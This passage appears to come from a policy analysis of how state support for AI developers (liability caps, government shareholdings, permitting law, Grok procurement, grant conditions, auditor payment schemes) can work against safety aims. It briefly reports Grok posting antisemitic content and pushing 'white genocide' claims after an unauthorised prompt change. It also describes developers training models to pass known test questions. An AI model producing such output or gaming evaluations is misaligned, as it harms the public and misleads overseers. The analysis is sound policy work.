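The shared fund is more promising as a model. Each reactor owner may have to pay for another's accident, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety. After Three Mile Island the owners set up an institute that inspects all their plants. It is hard to say how much the fund contributed to this, because the accident had also frightened the industry and brought stricter regulation.

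Japan shows that removing the cap is not enough. Its law sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but the 2011 Fukushima accident caused far more damage than the plant's operator, TEPCO, could pay for. The state in effect guaranteed TEPCO's liability by financing the compensation through a special fund, and in 2012 it took a majority of the company's voting shares.

### How much liability would deter an early launch

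In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (first circulated in 2025), Tan (2026) asks how large a developer's liability must be to stop a dangerous race. In the model, two developers compete to launch artificial general intelligence first. The winner takes nearly the whole prize, but a catastrophe hurts both equally, whoever caused it.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, two developers compete to launch first and win a prize worth 10. A launch has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, in which each developer would lose 100. A developer that launches first can expect 10 − 20 = −10. If it waits, its rival launches and it faces the same risk without the prize, so it can expect −20. It therefore launches, although both would be better off if neither did.

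A worse catastrophe doesn't make waiting the better choice. If each developer lost 200 in the catastrophe, launching would bring −30 and waiting −40, so launching would still be better by 10. The loss from the catastrophe appears in both results and cancels out. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which developers launch despite an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

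Private liability doesn't cancel out, because only the developer that launches has to pay it. Tan finds that the suicide region disappears when this liability is at least the total harm to both developers, or twice the harm to one. In the example that total is 200, so a developer that launches faces an expected payment of 40 and an expected payoff of −50, and it prefers to wait. If liability were capped at 20, the expected payment would fall to 4 and the expected payoff from launching would rise to −14, so the race would resume.

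Liability is limited by what a company can pay. If a developer worth $900 billion causes $10 trillion of harm, most of the damages will go unpaid. A $1 trillion cap on its liability would therefore not change its incentives, but a $1 billion cap would change them greatly. Tan accepts that nobody could enforce liability after an existential disaster, but argues that the threat of liability still deters, because a developer cannot know in advance whether a fault will end civilisation or cause a smaller disaster that leaves courts able to act.

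That argument supports some deterrence, but not necessarily enough to offset the prize. Tan also assumes that the second developer gets almost nothing, which may overstate how hard the race is to stop, since several AI companies now earn large revenues side by side. He proposes that the winner share its prize with the loser. If the loser received 4 and the winner 6, the gain from launching first would fall from 10 to 2, and much less liability would remove it.

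### Washington's proposed shareholdings

In 2026 the US government discussed taking shares in leading AI developers. Deutscher (2026) reported in June, in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, that White House officials had talked with Altman for more than a year about a plan for OpenAI to donate shares. A public fund would hold the shares, and its returns might go to American households. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50 percent of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

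By July, a 5 percent government stake in OpenAI was under discussion with the company, worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation, according to *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026). The government might seek the same share of other developers, and 5 percent of Anthropic would be worth $48.25 billion. The talks were at an early stage, and the plan might need an act of Congress.

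A donation of shares transfers value from the company to the state, so it is not support for the developer. It matters here because of what the state may do afterwards or what the company hopes to receive in return.

The government's stake in the chip maker Intel is the closest precedent. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 percent of the company for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid. It bought the shares below the market price, so Intel gave up at least as much as it got. But the government cancelled its right to reclaim $2.2 billion of earlier grants, which made that support less conditional. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so the stake gave it little formal control.

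The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was not considering a stake in Nvidia because the company did not need financial support. But in August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. The government therefore stood to earn money from sales it had restricted for security reasons.

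### When the owner also decides on releases

A state that owns part of a developer has a financial reason to approve its models. If a safety review blocked a release and OpenAI's value fell by 10 percent, a 5 percent stake would lose about $4.3 billion and a 50 percent stake would lose $42.6 billion. Fines create less of a conflict because the government collects the money. A $1 billion fine would reduce the value of a 5 percent stake by only about $50 million.

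A loss of $4.3 billion is small for a government that spends about $7 trillion a year. The political pressure could be stronger than the financial pressure, especially if households receive the returns. A 5 percent stake in OpenAI, shared among about 130 million households, comes to roughly $330 per household, too little for most voters to miss. A 50 percent stake comes to about $3,300 per household, and a government that delayed a launch might have to explain to voters why their shares had lost value.

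Evidence from other industries suggests that the concern is real. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private organisations under American clean air and drinking water laws. The public ones broke the rules more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them. Governments fully owned those organisations, so a 5 percent stake might have a much weaker effect.

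Separating the two roles can reduce the conflict. Until 2010, the US Minerals Management Service both collected the government's income from offshore oil and regulated drilling safety. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the government split those tasks between different agencies. With AI, the roles are already mixed. The Commerce Department lifted export controls on Anthropic on 1 July 2026, a day before news of the 5 percent proposal. Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memorandum against Anthropic, is also vice chair of the task force and is working on standards for how developers report incidents.

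Supporters of public ownership can reply that the state could use its shares to promote caution. As an owner, it could ask for information that a regulator cannot easily get and vote for directors who take safety seriously. If the state held equal shares in every leading developer, it would also care less about which one won the race.

A 5 percent holding can't outvote the other shareholders, and the government would give up most of its influence anyway if it made a promise like the one in the Intel deal. A "golden share", which carries special veto rights, is more powerful. Deutscher notes that the government's golden share in US Steel lets it veto the closure of production plants. A similar share in an AI developer could let the government block a release until an independent test is complete.

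But the government of the day would control that veto and might not use it for caution. If the Pentagon had held a golden share over Anthropic's usage policy in February 2026, it could have tried to remove the two bans without the company's agreement. The case for public ownership is therefore strongest when the terms let the state delay a release but not order one or remove a safety commitment. Governments can also influence companies by means other than ownership. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer write that in November 2026 the president and vice president pressed Nvidia's board to bring back its former chief executive, and the board did.

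### Questions to ask of a guarantee, cap or stake

An analyst can put the following questions to the text of the law or contract, and to the officials who negotiated it.

- Whose loss does it cover? A loan guarantee protects lenders, a cap on damages protects the company from its victims, and a single deal may do both.
- How much of the loss does the developer still bear if it launches after a failed safety test, and how much if it delays?
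- Is the limit lower than what the developer could actually pay? If it is higher, the cap changes little, and compulsory insurance or a shared fund may matter more.
- Does the protection end if the developer breaks a safety commitment or hides an incident? A guarantee that lapses in those cases gives the developer a reason to behave well.
- If no written guarantee exists, do interest rates, credit ratings or lenders' own papers suggest that they expect one?
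- Which official votes the government's shares, and does that person also decide on releases, contracts or penalties?
- Can the state use its shares only to slow a release, or also to speed one up and drop restrictions on use?
- What did the government give up in return for the shares, such as a right to reclaim earlier grants?

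## Governments whose support contradicts their own safety policy

A government can work against its own safety policy without owning shares in a developer. One ministry can pay for what another is trying to slow down, even if each is doing its job properly. Climate officials have dealt with this problem since at least 2009, when the G20 countries promised to phase out "inefficient" fossil fuel subsidies that many of them were still paying. Governments can also apply the climate officials' methods for finding contradictions to AI, though some of those methods failed in ways that could easily recur.

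### How climate officials looked for contradictions

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps an inventory of government support for fossil fuels. It lists more than 1,300 measures in about 50 countries, using amounts from budgets and tax records, and does not assess whether each measure does harm. The International Energy Agency instead compares domestic prices with world market prices. If petrol costs $1.00 a litre on the world market and a country sells 10 billion litres at home for $0.60 a litre, the agency counts a $4 billion subsidy, regardless of the amount recorded in the budget.

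The totals depend heavily on the definition. For 2022, the International Monetary Fund counted $1.3 trillion of support that held prices below the cost of supply, or $7 trillion including pollution and other costs that prices left out. British governments said for years that they gave no fossil fuel subsidies, because their definition excluded their tax breaks for oil producers. Support continued even after the inventories made it easier to see, and the IMF's narrower figure more than doubled between 2020 and 2022 as governments shielded consumers from rising energy prices.

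The G20 also set up voluntary peer reviews, in which a country lists its own subsidies and a team from other countries and the OECD questions the list. China and the United States went first, in 2016, which shows that even rivals can take part. The American list included 16 tax breaks for fossil fuel producers that only Congress could repeal, and Congress left most of them in place. By 2019 only four more countries had completed a review. The G20 never agreed on what "inefficient" meant, so each country decided which of its subsidies the promise covered.

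The European Union set a stricter test for its Covid-19 recovery fund. Each member state had to show that no measure in its spending plan would significantly harm any of six environmental goals, such as limiting climate change and protecting biodiversity. The European Commission could not approve a plan if any measure failed. This "do no significant harm" test could therefore stop a harmful project before it received money, which an inventory can't do.

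But the test had gaps. The Commission's guidance allowed some gas-fired power plants that replaced coal, and a 2023 amendment exempted certain oil and gas projects needed for immediate energy security after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The test also covered only the spending in the recovery plans, so a state could pass it and still keep an old tax break for diesel.

### A procedure for AI

An analyst can combine these methods into four steps.

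1. List the government's safety aims, with the date and exact wording of each, and note whether it is binding.
2. List the programmes that support AI developers or their customers, including tax breaks and faster permits.
3. Look for a target that an aim and a programme share, such as the same model, the same company or the same stage of work.
4. Ask whether more of the programme means less of the aim.

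Suppose a health ministry wants hospitals to test every diagnostic AI system for six months before they rely on it, while an industry ministry pays a bonus to hospitals that start relying on one within three months of delivery. Both policies act on the time between delivery and use. If 25 of 40 hospitals earn the bonus, at most 15 can have tested the system for the full six months first. If the industry ministry paid for faster hospital networks instead, the two policies would share no target and the analyst could stop at step three.

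A clash at step four may still be defensible. Governments often have one agency promote an industry and another restrain it. This is reasonable if someone above both agencies weighs the two aims against each other, and the analyst should find out who that is.

A government can also remove the contradiction by openly dropping or changing its safety aim. Kraus gives several examples from 2025. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability.

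The hardest defence to check is that national AI capability is itself a safety aim. This defence applies the argument for backing a careful leader to countries instead of companies. It deserves weight if an official text identifies a danger and explains how the support reduces it. Without such a text, governments could use the argument to justify almost any subsidy.

If none of these defences holds, the support contradicts the government's safety policy. If the government publicly acknowledged what it was giving up and went ahead anyway, voters can judge the trade-off.

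### The White House accord and the permitting law

The US government's safety aims go beyond the White House Accord of 29 September 2026 and its voluntary promise of independent audits. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for testing frontier models for national security risks and for research on controlling them. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, with safeguards reduced or switched off so it could look for dangerous capabilities, according to Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI model access*.

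The day after the companies signed the accord, four senators released the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which speeds up federal permits for energy and infrastructure projects. Boston 25 News' *Senate reaches bipartisan deal on permitting bill to speed approvals of new energy projects* reported that supporters argued AI data centres were driving up demand for electricity. The Senate passed the bill by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November. The House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December (*U.S. House of Representatives vote on Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, 2026). President Trump signed it two days later (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026).

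The table draws on two National Law Review summaries of the law, *Top Ten Things to Know About BAAJA* and *BAAJA Permitting Reform*.

| Subject | Rule under the new law |
|---|---|
| Environmental reviews | One year for a short assessment and two for a full one; an extension needs the project sponsor's consent |
| Permits that follow a review | Participating agencies generally decide within 90 days of its publication |
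| Lawsuits | Opponents have 150 days to sue under several environmental laws |
| Faulty reviews | The project normally continues while the agency corrects the error, within 180 days |
| Federal loans and loan guarantees | No review under the main environmental law |
| Permits in effect on or after 6 November 2026 | Agencies can revoke or reopen them only in narrow circumstances |

*BAAJA Will Make It Easier and Faster to Build Data Centers*, by the environmental group NRDC, says that under the law a site can now fill up to two acres of streams and wetlands without an individual permit, four times the old limit. NRDC also expects faster approval of gas pipelines, which would help data centres that generate their own power. The Trump administration is considering more than 35 data centres on public land, and NRDC says judges will no longer be able to halt such a project on the grounds that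 officials skipped the environmental review.

The effect on any one site may be smaller. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) points out that building a data centre still depends first on community support and then on state and local permits.

The law also requires data centres to pay for the new power generation and transmission they need, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer reply that utilities need only obtain "reasonable financial assurances" that they can recover the money, often from a shell company. Suppose a utility spends $300 million on new lines for a data centre and holds assurances worth $200 million. If the owner goes bankrupt before paying anything, the utility's other customers could have to pay the remaining $100 million.

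Sheppard's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026) gives a more favourable reading of the version the Senate passed. Utilities must obtain assurances or contributions before they build, and service agreements must let them keep recovering costs even if the customer leaves. The risk to other customers will depend on the size of the assurances that utilities demand. A list of support should include this risk alongside the value of the faster permits.

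### Whether faster building contradicts the accord

The accord and the permitting law are only indirectly connected. The law affects how fast developers can get more computing power, and the accord affects how they check the systems they build with it. Faster data centre construction would undermine the accord if developers produced models faster than auditors could examine them. For example, if two audit teams each need three months per model, they can examine eight models a year. If new data centres let the six companies produce twelve a year, the companies would have to hire more auditors, wait for audits or leave four models unexamined.

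The law does not require companies to choose the last option. According to Legal 500's description of the September text, its data-centre provisions cover who pays for the grid, how on-site batteries can sell power, and what data centres must report about their electricity use. One definition explicitly includes sites for training AI, but none of the three provisions concerns how developers test their models. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, cheaper computing power can raise or lower safety, depending on a safety tax that nobody has measured. The law therefore does not contradict the accord's text, and its effect on the accord's purpose is unknown.

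The energy bill is harder to describe as an open trade-off between AI safety and faster building. WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026) reports objections about pollution, clean water and tribal rights, so Congress knew it was accepting some environmental risk in return for faster building. But the danger of building powerful AI sooner appears in neither those objections nor the sponsors' arguments reported by Boston 25 News.

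The other defences add little. One is that Congress wrote the law while the White House arranged the accord, but Trump backed both and could have asked how they would affect each other. WXXI News quotes him praising the bill for "ENERGY INDEPENDENCE and DOMINANCE". That is a case for national capability, but it gives no reason to think the bill would make AI safer.

The law's limits on revoking permits could weaken future enforcement. If an operator refused the audits it agreed to in the accord, a later government might want to suspend its data centre's federal permit until it cooperated. The law allows agencies to revoke permits for violations, changes in law or urgent harm, but breaking a voluntary accord is not a violation of law. If a court found the agency had acted in bad faith, an operator that had spent $4 billion on construction could recover up to $2 billion. According to National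 Law Review's *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, the bill as introduced also required agencies to prove any exception by "clear and convincing evidence".

This matters only for data centres that need a federal permit, and Congress could reopen the question by making audits compulsory. It still limits what an administration can do on its own if companies ignore the accord.

### Broadband money and state AI laws

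In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directs the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considers onerous and, as far as federal law allows, to deny states with such laws part of the funding from a $42.45 billion broadband programme. That part is the money left over after states have paid to build networks. Officials estimate it at about $21 billion, or $375 million each if split equally among the 56 eligible states and territories. The order also directs agencies to consider similar conditions for their other discretionary grants.

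The broadband money goes to states, so it isn't support for AI developers, but developers gain if a state keeps the money by repealing, or no longer enforcing, a law that binds them. Earlier in 2025, Congress had considered tying broadband money to state AI laws as part of a proposed ban on enforcing many of those laws, but the Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1.

Whether the order works against the accord depends on which laws the department lists. The order criticises a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, which has little in common with the accord. But California's frontier AI law, like the accord, covers the checks that frontier developers carry out on their own systems. A state that gave up such a law to protect its broadband money would remove a binding duty and leave only a voluntary promise.

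The administration's best defence is that it wants one national standard instead of 50 different ones. A developer that has to write a separate report for every state may have less time for safety work. The order also openly states its aim of a "minimally burdensome" national framework, and it recommends that a future federal law leave state child safety laws in place.

But a national standard cannot replace a state's duties until it exists. If the government withholds money over a frontier safety law before Congress has passed an equivalent, it punishes a state for requiring the kind of caution that the government asks companies to adopt voluntarily. That would contradict the accord despite the defence. There is no contradiction if the department lists only laws like Colorado's, or lists frontier safety laws only after Congress has replaced them. The order predates the accord by nine months,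 so the administration could resolve the matter by stating that the funding condition does not apply to frontier safety laws.

### Federal purchases of Grok

In July 2025 the Defense Department gave xAI an agreement worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling as Anthropic's. That September the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, arranged for each agency to use xAI's Grok models until March 2027 for a total of 42 cents. xAI earns almost nothing at that price, but it benefits because thousands of officials might get used to Grok and larger contracts could follow.

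Grok had a poor safety record when the government made these deals. In July 2025, days before xAI announced the Defense Department agreement, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. In January 2026, while several countries were investigating Grok for making sexualised images of real people, Hegseth said the department would bring Grok onto its networks.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued a memorandum with the government's own rules for risky AI. The memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before use, assess its effects, keep monitoring it and give people a way to appeal. An agency that can't meet the minimum requirements must stop using the system unless a senior official grants a waiver.

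These rules apply to particular uses of AI, so an agency can buy Grok without breaking them. Drafting a press release with Grok is not a high-impact use. But if a benefits office uses Grok to summarise 10,000 disability claims and its staff decide the claims mainly from the summaries, the rules apply in full. The analyst should ask each agency for its list of AI uses, its test results and any waivers. Without these, the analyst can show that the purchases are in tension with the rules, but not that they contradict them.

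The memorandum also does not cover national security systems, so much of the Defense Department's work is unlikely to contradict it. But the department could still be contradicting its own stated reasons for excluding Anthropic. It argued that it needed models that would reliably perform as expected. In May 2025, xAI said that an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions had made it bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. If the department is worried about unpredictable models, it should at least test every supplier's product for that kind of fault.

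CAISI's agreement with xAI gives the government some independent knowledge of xAI's models. But CAISI tests for national security dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, and a model could pass all of its tests and still summarise disability claims badly. The results would be a poor substitute for the tests the memorandum requires of an agency.

The purchases may be harder to reconcile with another federal rule. Engadget notes that a July 2025 order bars agencies from buying AI systems that "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The May episode looks like such manipulation. xAI could reply that it corrected the change within days and that the rule should apply to the product agencies now receive. That reply is fair if the agencies have tested whether a similar change could happen again.

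### The European Union

The European Commission plans to raise €20 billion for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, adding to the EU's AI Factories. Meanwhile, a 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act, the Digital Omnibus, has delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. For systems such as those that sort job applications or assess borrowers, the deadline moved from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI in regulated products like medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

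Cheap computing and the delayed duties mostly affect different things. The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers must evaluate them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Those duties have applied since August 2025 and the delay doesn't change them, so a developer that gets public support to train such a model in a gigafactory must still meet them.

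The delay itself is a trade-off that the EU made publicly. The Commission published its proposal and argued that companies could not prepare properly because the technical standards were late, and the European Parliament and the member states approved the change. Critics may think 16 more months without protection for job applicants is too long, but they can see who agreed to it and why.

A contradiction could still arise in individual grants. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Suppose a company receives free computing time on condition that it launches its hiring software by November 2027. The public would be subsidizing a launch one month before the duties begin, and the company might then avoid them for years. An analyst could find such cases by comparing the launch dates in support agreements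 with the dates in the Act.

### The United Kingdom

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. After winning, Labour said in the King's Speech that it would seek to legislate, but by autumn 2026 it had not introduced a bill. Over the same period, the government created AI Growth Zones, where data centres get help with planning permission and power connections, and signed partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI.

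The government can partly defend this by pointing to the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and has published its findings. The partnerships also provide for cooperation with the institute, so a minister could argue that close relations with developers give the state knowledge it would need to write a good law. The change in the institute's name and priorities was also public.

The British government has not openly withdrawn its promise of binding rules, so it can't claim that its aim has changed. On present evidence, it has broken or postponed the promise, but its growth zones don't contradict it, because they don't stop Parliament from passing a law. There would be a contradiction if ministers had held back the bill to secure a particular investment or partnership. Internal papers might show this, for example if officials advised delaying the bill until a company had chosen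 a British site. The dates alone can't show it, because the change of government in Washington and a general fear of driving away investment are also plausible reasons for the delay.

### China

China's subsidies, such as Beijing's and Shenzhen's payments towards computing costs, often go to companies that its safety rules also cover. National rules in force since August 2023 require services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register before they reach the public. A 2024 technical standard sets out part of the testing. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer.

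A subsidy for computing makes it cheaper to build a model but does not remove the need to register it. China declares in its 2023 rules that it gives equal weight to development and security. Some local governments also pay a bonus to companies whose models complete registration, which rewards compliance. But a bonus with an early deadline could encourage companies to train a model to pass the known questions without making it safer in general.

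China's 2023 rules exempt research and development that does not provide a service to the public, so a city can subsidise the training of a powerful model for internal use without any of the public registration tests. Much of the testing under those rules concerns political and social content. China's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2025 warns that people could lose control of AI systems, but it is not binding. Whether such a subsidy contradicts the framework depends on what the city asks the developer to do about loss of control, so an analyst needs to read the terms of the subsidy as well as the national rules.

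## Writing and enforcing conditions that reduce the conflict

A city that subsidises a developer's computing can write safety duties into the agreement as conditions, which the developer accepts in return for the support. A drafter should begin with conditions that cost little and need little checking. That usually means removing terms that penalise the developer for caution before adding penalties for carelessness.

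### Dates that move when a test fails

The first condition to address is the deadline. In the worked case of the delayed launch, an automatic extension for safety delays removed the pressure that the grant had added. The developer still has to wait for its money, but waiting four months for $150 million costs only about $2 million at 4 percent interest. With an extension, the public gets the system later, and an agency whose budget lapses in September has to arrange in advance to pay after that date.

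A developer could abuse the extension by blaming safety for an ordinary delay. Suppose a model is three months late because of a software fault, and the developer also finds a safety problem that takes a week to repair. The developer then has a reason to claim a three-month extension. An outside assessor should therefore confirm the problem and the time it takes to repair. A fixed limit on extensions would also discourage abuse but, as in the worked case, would not help a developer whose repair takes longer than the limit.

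The extension has to cover every payment that depends on the launch. Moving the grant's date does little good if the developer's computing credits still expire in December or its bank can recall a loan when the original date passes.

### Paying for tests and for safety research

The funder can also pay a tranche when the developer completes an independent test. As the worked case showed, the developer earns this money even if it fails the test, so the contract must separately require it to repair serious faults before launch. If the funder takes this tranche out of a grant it was going to pay anyway, the only extra cost is the assessor's fee.

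A developer can most easily get around this condition by using an easy test. If it chooses its own questions, it could pick ones its model has already seen in training. The assessor should choose the questions, keep them secret, and record how long its staff spent trying to draw out the model's dangerous abilities.

Free computing time reserved for safety research makes safety work cheaper without making capability research cheaper, unless the developer moves its own computers to other work in response. Suppose a developer uses 6 million processor-hours a year for safety and receives another 4 million. If it then cuts its own share to 2 million, the total is still 6 million, and the grant has freed 4 million hours for capability research. A "maintenance of effort" rule, as used in American education grants, would address this by requiring the developer to keep up its own contribution. In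 this example, it would have to show 10 million hours in total. The rule needs a baseline from before the award and an agreed definition of safety research, which developers will want to make broad.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models the same displacement between companies. An AI provider does safety training that benefits every firm building on its system, and each firm can add more. If a firm wants 100 units of safety work and the provider supplies 60, the firm adds 40. If a subsidy leads the provider to supply 80, the firm adds only 20, and the total stays at 100. To raise the total in that situation, the government has to subsidise the firms. A subsidy to the provider raises it only when the firms have stopped adding their own safety work.

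For firms that add their own safety work, total safety work is proportional to λ^(−1/(1+β)), where λ is the cost of a unit of that work and β measures how quickly accidents fall as safety training grows. If β is 1, a subsidy that halves the cost raises the total by about 41 percent. A required minimum changes nothing unless it exceeds the 100 units the firm already wanted. A funder that asks a careful developer to follow its current practice may therefore get no extra safety, though the condition makes that practice harder to abandon.

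These results concern everyday errors such as toxic answers or bad advice, and the model leaves out catastrophic risks. It also assumes that audits and fines work perfectly, which makes both look better compared with subsidies than they would be in practice.

### Protecting limits on use

A buyer can protect a developer's published use restrictions by attaching them to the contract and agreeing that they override any general clause on lawful use. The buyer would also promise not to act against the developer's other business if the two disagree, though it could still end the contract. This second promise would have mattered more to Anthropic, which could have lost far more than the value of the contract by refusing the Pentagon's terms.

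This arrangement gives the buyer less flexibility, and it may need a second supplier for the uses on the list. The buyer also needs protection, because a developer could add a restriction after signing to escape a task it finds unprofitable. Only restrictions listed when the contract is signed should count. If the developer later wants to add another, it can give notice and let the buyer leave without penalty.

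One agency's promise in such a contract might not stop another agency, or a later government, from using an exclusion power that Congress has granted. The clause would still give the developer written evidence that the government knew of the restrictions and accepted them.

### Who judges the test, and how to pay them

The official who announced a project has a reason to want it finished. A separate body should therefore decide whether the developer has passed a test or earned an extension, and report to the funder and the developer at the same time. This adds a fee and some delay. Either side can still get around this safeguard by choosing a friendly assessor or hinting that an uncooperative one will get no more work.

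In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait for a set period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

Paying from public funds solves that problem but raises the question of what to pay for. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows how paying evaluators a bounty for each unsafe system they find can fail. In the paper's simulation, 50 private evaluators oversee 50 AI companies. An evaluator can pay for good tools and staff, which cost 1 unit and give it a 60 percent chance of catching an unsafe company, or save the money and catch none. The companies see the evaluator's choice before they decide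 how safe to be.

The table shows an evaluator's profit for each company it oversees when the government pays 1.2 units and the companies work safely only under a careful evaluator.

| The government pays the evaluator | Careful evaluator | Careless evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Only for an unsafe system it finds | −1 | 0 |
| Always, unless it misses an unsafe system | +0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a careful evaluator deters the companies from unsafe work, so it finds nothing and earns nothing. It then stops investing, and the companies return to unsafe work. Under the other scheme, which Bova and colleagues call a "vigilant" incentive, the evaluator earns its fee for deterring unsafe work even when it finds none.

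The vigilant scheme has a weakness too. Once the companies work safely out of habit, a careless evaluator keeps the full 1.2 units, while a careful one keeps 0.2. Evaluators then gradually become careless, and in the simulation some companies return to unsafe work.

A larger difficulty is that the government has to discover what the evaluator missed, which the model assumes it always does. If the government rechecked only one company in ten, a careless evaluator would lose its payment 10 percent of the time, and careful work would pay only if the payment exceeded 10 units instead of 1. Bova and colleagues accept that their scheme needs a government that can itself monitor the industry. A funder that hires outside assessors because it has no experts will struggle to use the scheme.

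### Whether to reward caution or punish carelessness

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) compared the two approaches in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, using the short race from their earlier work. In that race, unsafe development can spread even though everyone would be better off developing safely. Safe developers move at speed 1 and unsafe ones at 1.5, and developers tend to copy whoever is doing well.

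The paper adds two kinds of safe developer. One punishes unsafe rivals by slowing them down, for example by reporting them or refusing to work with them. The other speeds up safe rivals by sharing staff or knowledge. Either way, the developer that acts loses some speed itself.

Let s be the speed of unsafe work, g the speed a reward adds for its recipient, and c the speed the giver loses. Ordinary safe developers tend to displace unsafe ones when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78 percent here. For developers that reward safe work, the threshold is 1 − (1 + g − c)/(3s). If a reward adds 3 to the recipient's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's, the threshold falls to 44 percent. Developers that give rewards remain rare, because safe developers that accept rewards without giving any do better still. But the givers displace some unsafe developers before being displaced by other safe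 developers.

Punishment reduces unsafe work over a wider range of costs than rewards do. Rewards reduce it more only when they are expensive to give but add far more speed than they cost. When disaster is unlikely, rewards become the better choice, because developers as a group gain from moving fast and cheap, strong punishment slows them down. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are safer when a technology's danger is unknown, and that punishment is more effective once the danger is known to be high.

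The model probably makes punishment look worse than it is for AI, because it assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If a disaster also harmed hospitals or the public, caution would be worth more, and some of the punishment that the paper counts as over-regulation would be justified. The developers in the model also slow themselves down when they reward or punish one another, whereas a government doesn't slow itself down by giving a grant. The results help show how the two tools differ, but they are of little use for deciding how large a grant or fine should be.

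A grant with conditions is closer to the model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021). Before each race, two developers may pledge to work safely, and the pledge binds them only if both accept. If a developer pledges and then works unsafely, either its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A developer that refuses to pledge can work as it likes.

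When risk is low, most developers refuse to pledge and move fast. When risk is moderate, developers that pledge, keep their word and punish cheats become the most common. When risk is high, developers work safely even without a pledge. Punishing only broken pledges therefore gives the best result for developers in all three cases, without anyone having to measure the risk beforehand. Some developers pledge and cheat if the punishment is weak compared with what the punisher loses by imposing it. Halving an institution's penalty also worsens results at moderate risk.

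At moderate risk, developers gain no lead by refusing to pledge, because those that would have kept their word respond to a refusal by working unsafely too. In reality, this response would endanger the public with two careless companies instead of one. A funder can do better by giving the money only to developers that sign. A developer that turns down the grant isn't bound by its conditions, so such conditions can't replace a law against the most dangerous conduct.

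### The duties on federal land that lasted six months

The United States tried to attach safety duties to AI infrastructure in January 2025. President Biden's Executive Order 14141 (Federal Register, 2025) told the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each where companies could build frontier AI data centres. The companies would pay fair market rent, so the support consisted of access to scarce sites and help with permits and grid connections.

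The leases were to require security standards for protecting model weights. Companies that owned or operated the data centres also had to sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to support research and evaluations on any model they developed, ran or stored there. The leases set a target of full operation by the end of 2027. Under the order, companies that missed the target would not automatically lose their leases, so it put less pressure on safety work than a payment deadline would have.

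The evaluation duty had two gaps. It required companies to help assess a model's risks, but not to fix a fault or delay a launch if the results were bad. It also covered only models connected with the site, so a developer could have kept its most dangerous model in a private data centre elsewhere. The departments could leave out a term they judged did not serve national security or the public interest.

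President Trump revoked the whole order on 23 July 2025, before the departments had leased any site under it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) criticised the old order for "pages of DEI and climate requirements". That complaint doesn't apply to the security and evaluation duties, which the revocation also removed. The replacement order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), directs the Commerce Department to offer financial support that could include loans, guarantees, grants and tax incentives, but attaches no duty to test or secure AI models.

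Drafters can make a safety duty more likely to survive a change of government by putting it in its own document, apart from unrelated policies that the next government may dislike. A signed contract protects the duty better than an instruction to write one, because revoking the order would not by itself have removed the evaluation duty from a lease that a company had already signed.

### What happened with chips and dangerous biology

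The CHIPS Act of 2022 offered $39 billion for semiconductor manufacturing in the United States, and the signed contracts include its conditions. For ten years, a recipient may not materially expand advanced chip production in China or a few other countries. It also may not knowingly do joint research with, or license technology to, certain foreign organisations where this raises national security concerns. A recipient that breaks either rule can lose its whole award.

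The Commerce Department made the expansion rule checkable. It defined a material expansion as an increase of more than 5 percent in a plant's production capacity, achieved by adding clean rooms or other physical space, which an inspector can measure. AI safety conditions would benefit from similar tests where possible, such as whether a named assessor received access to the model 60 days before launch.

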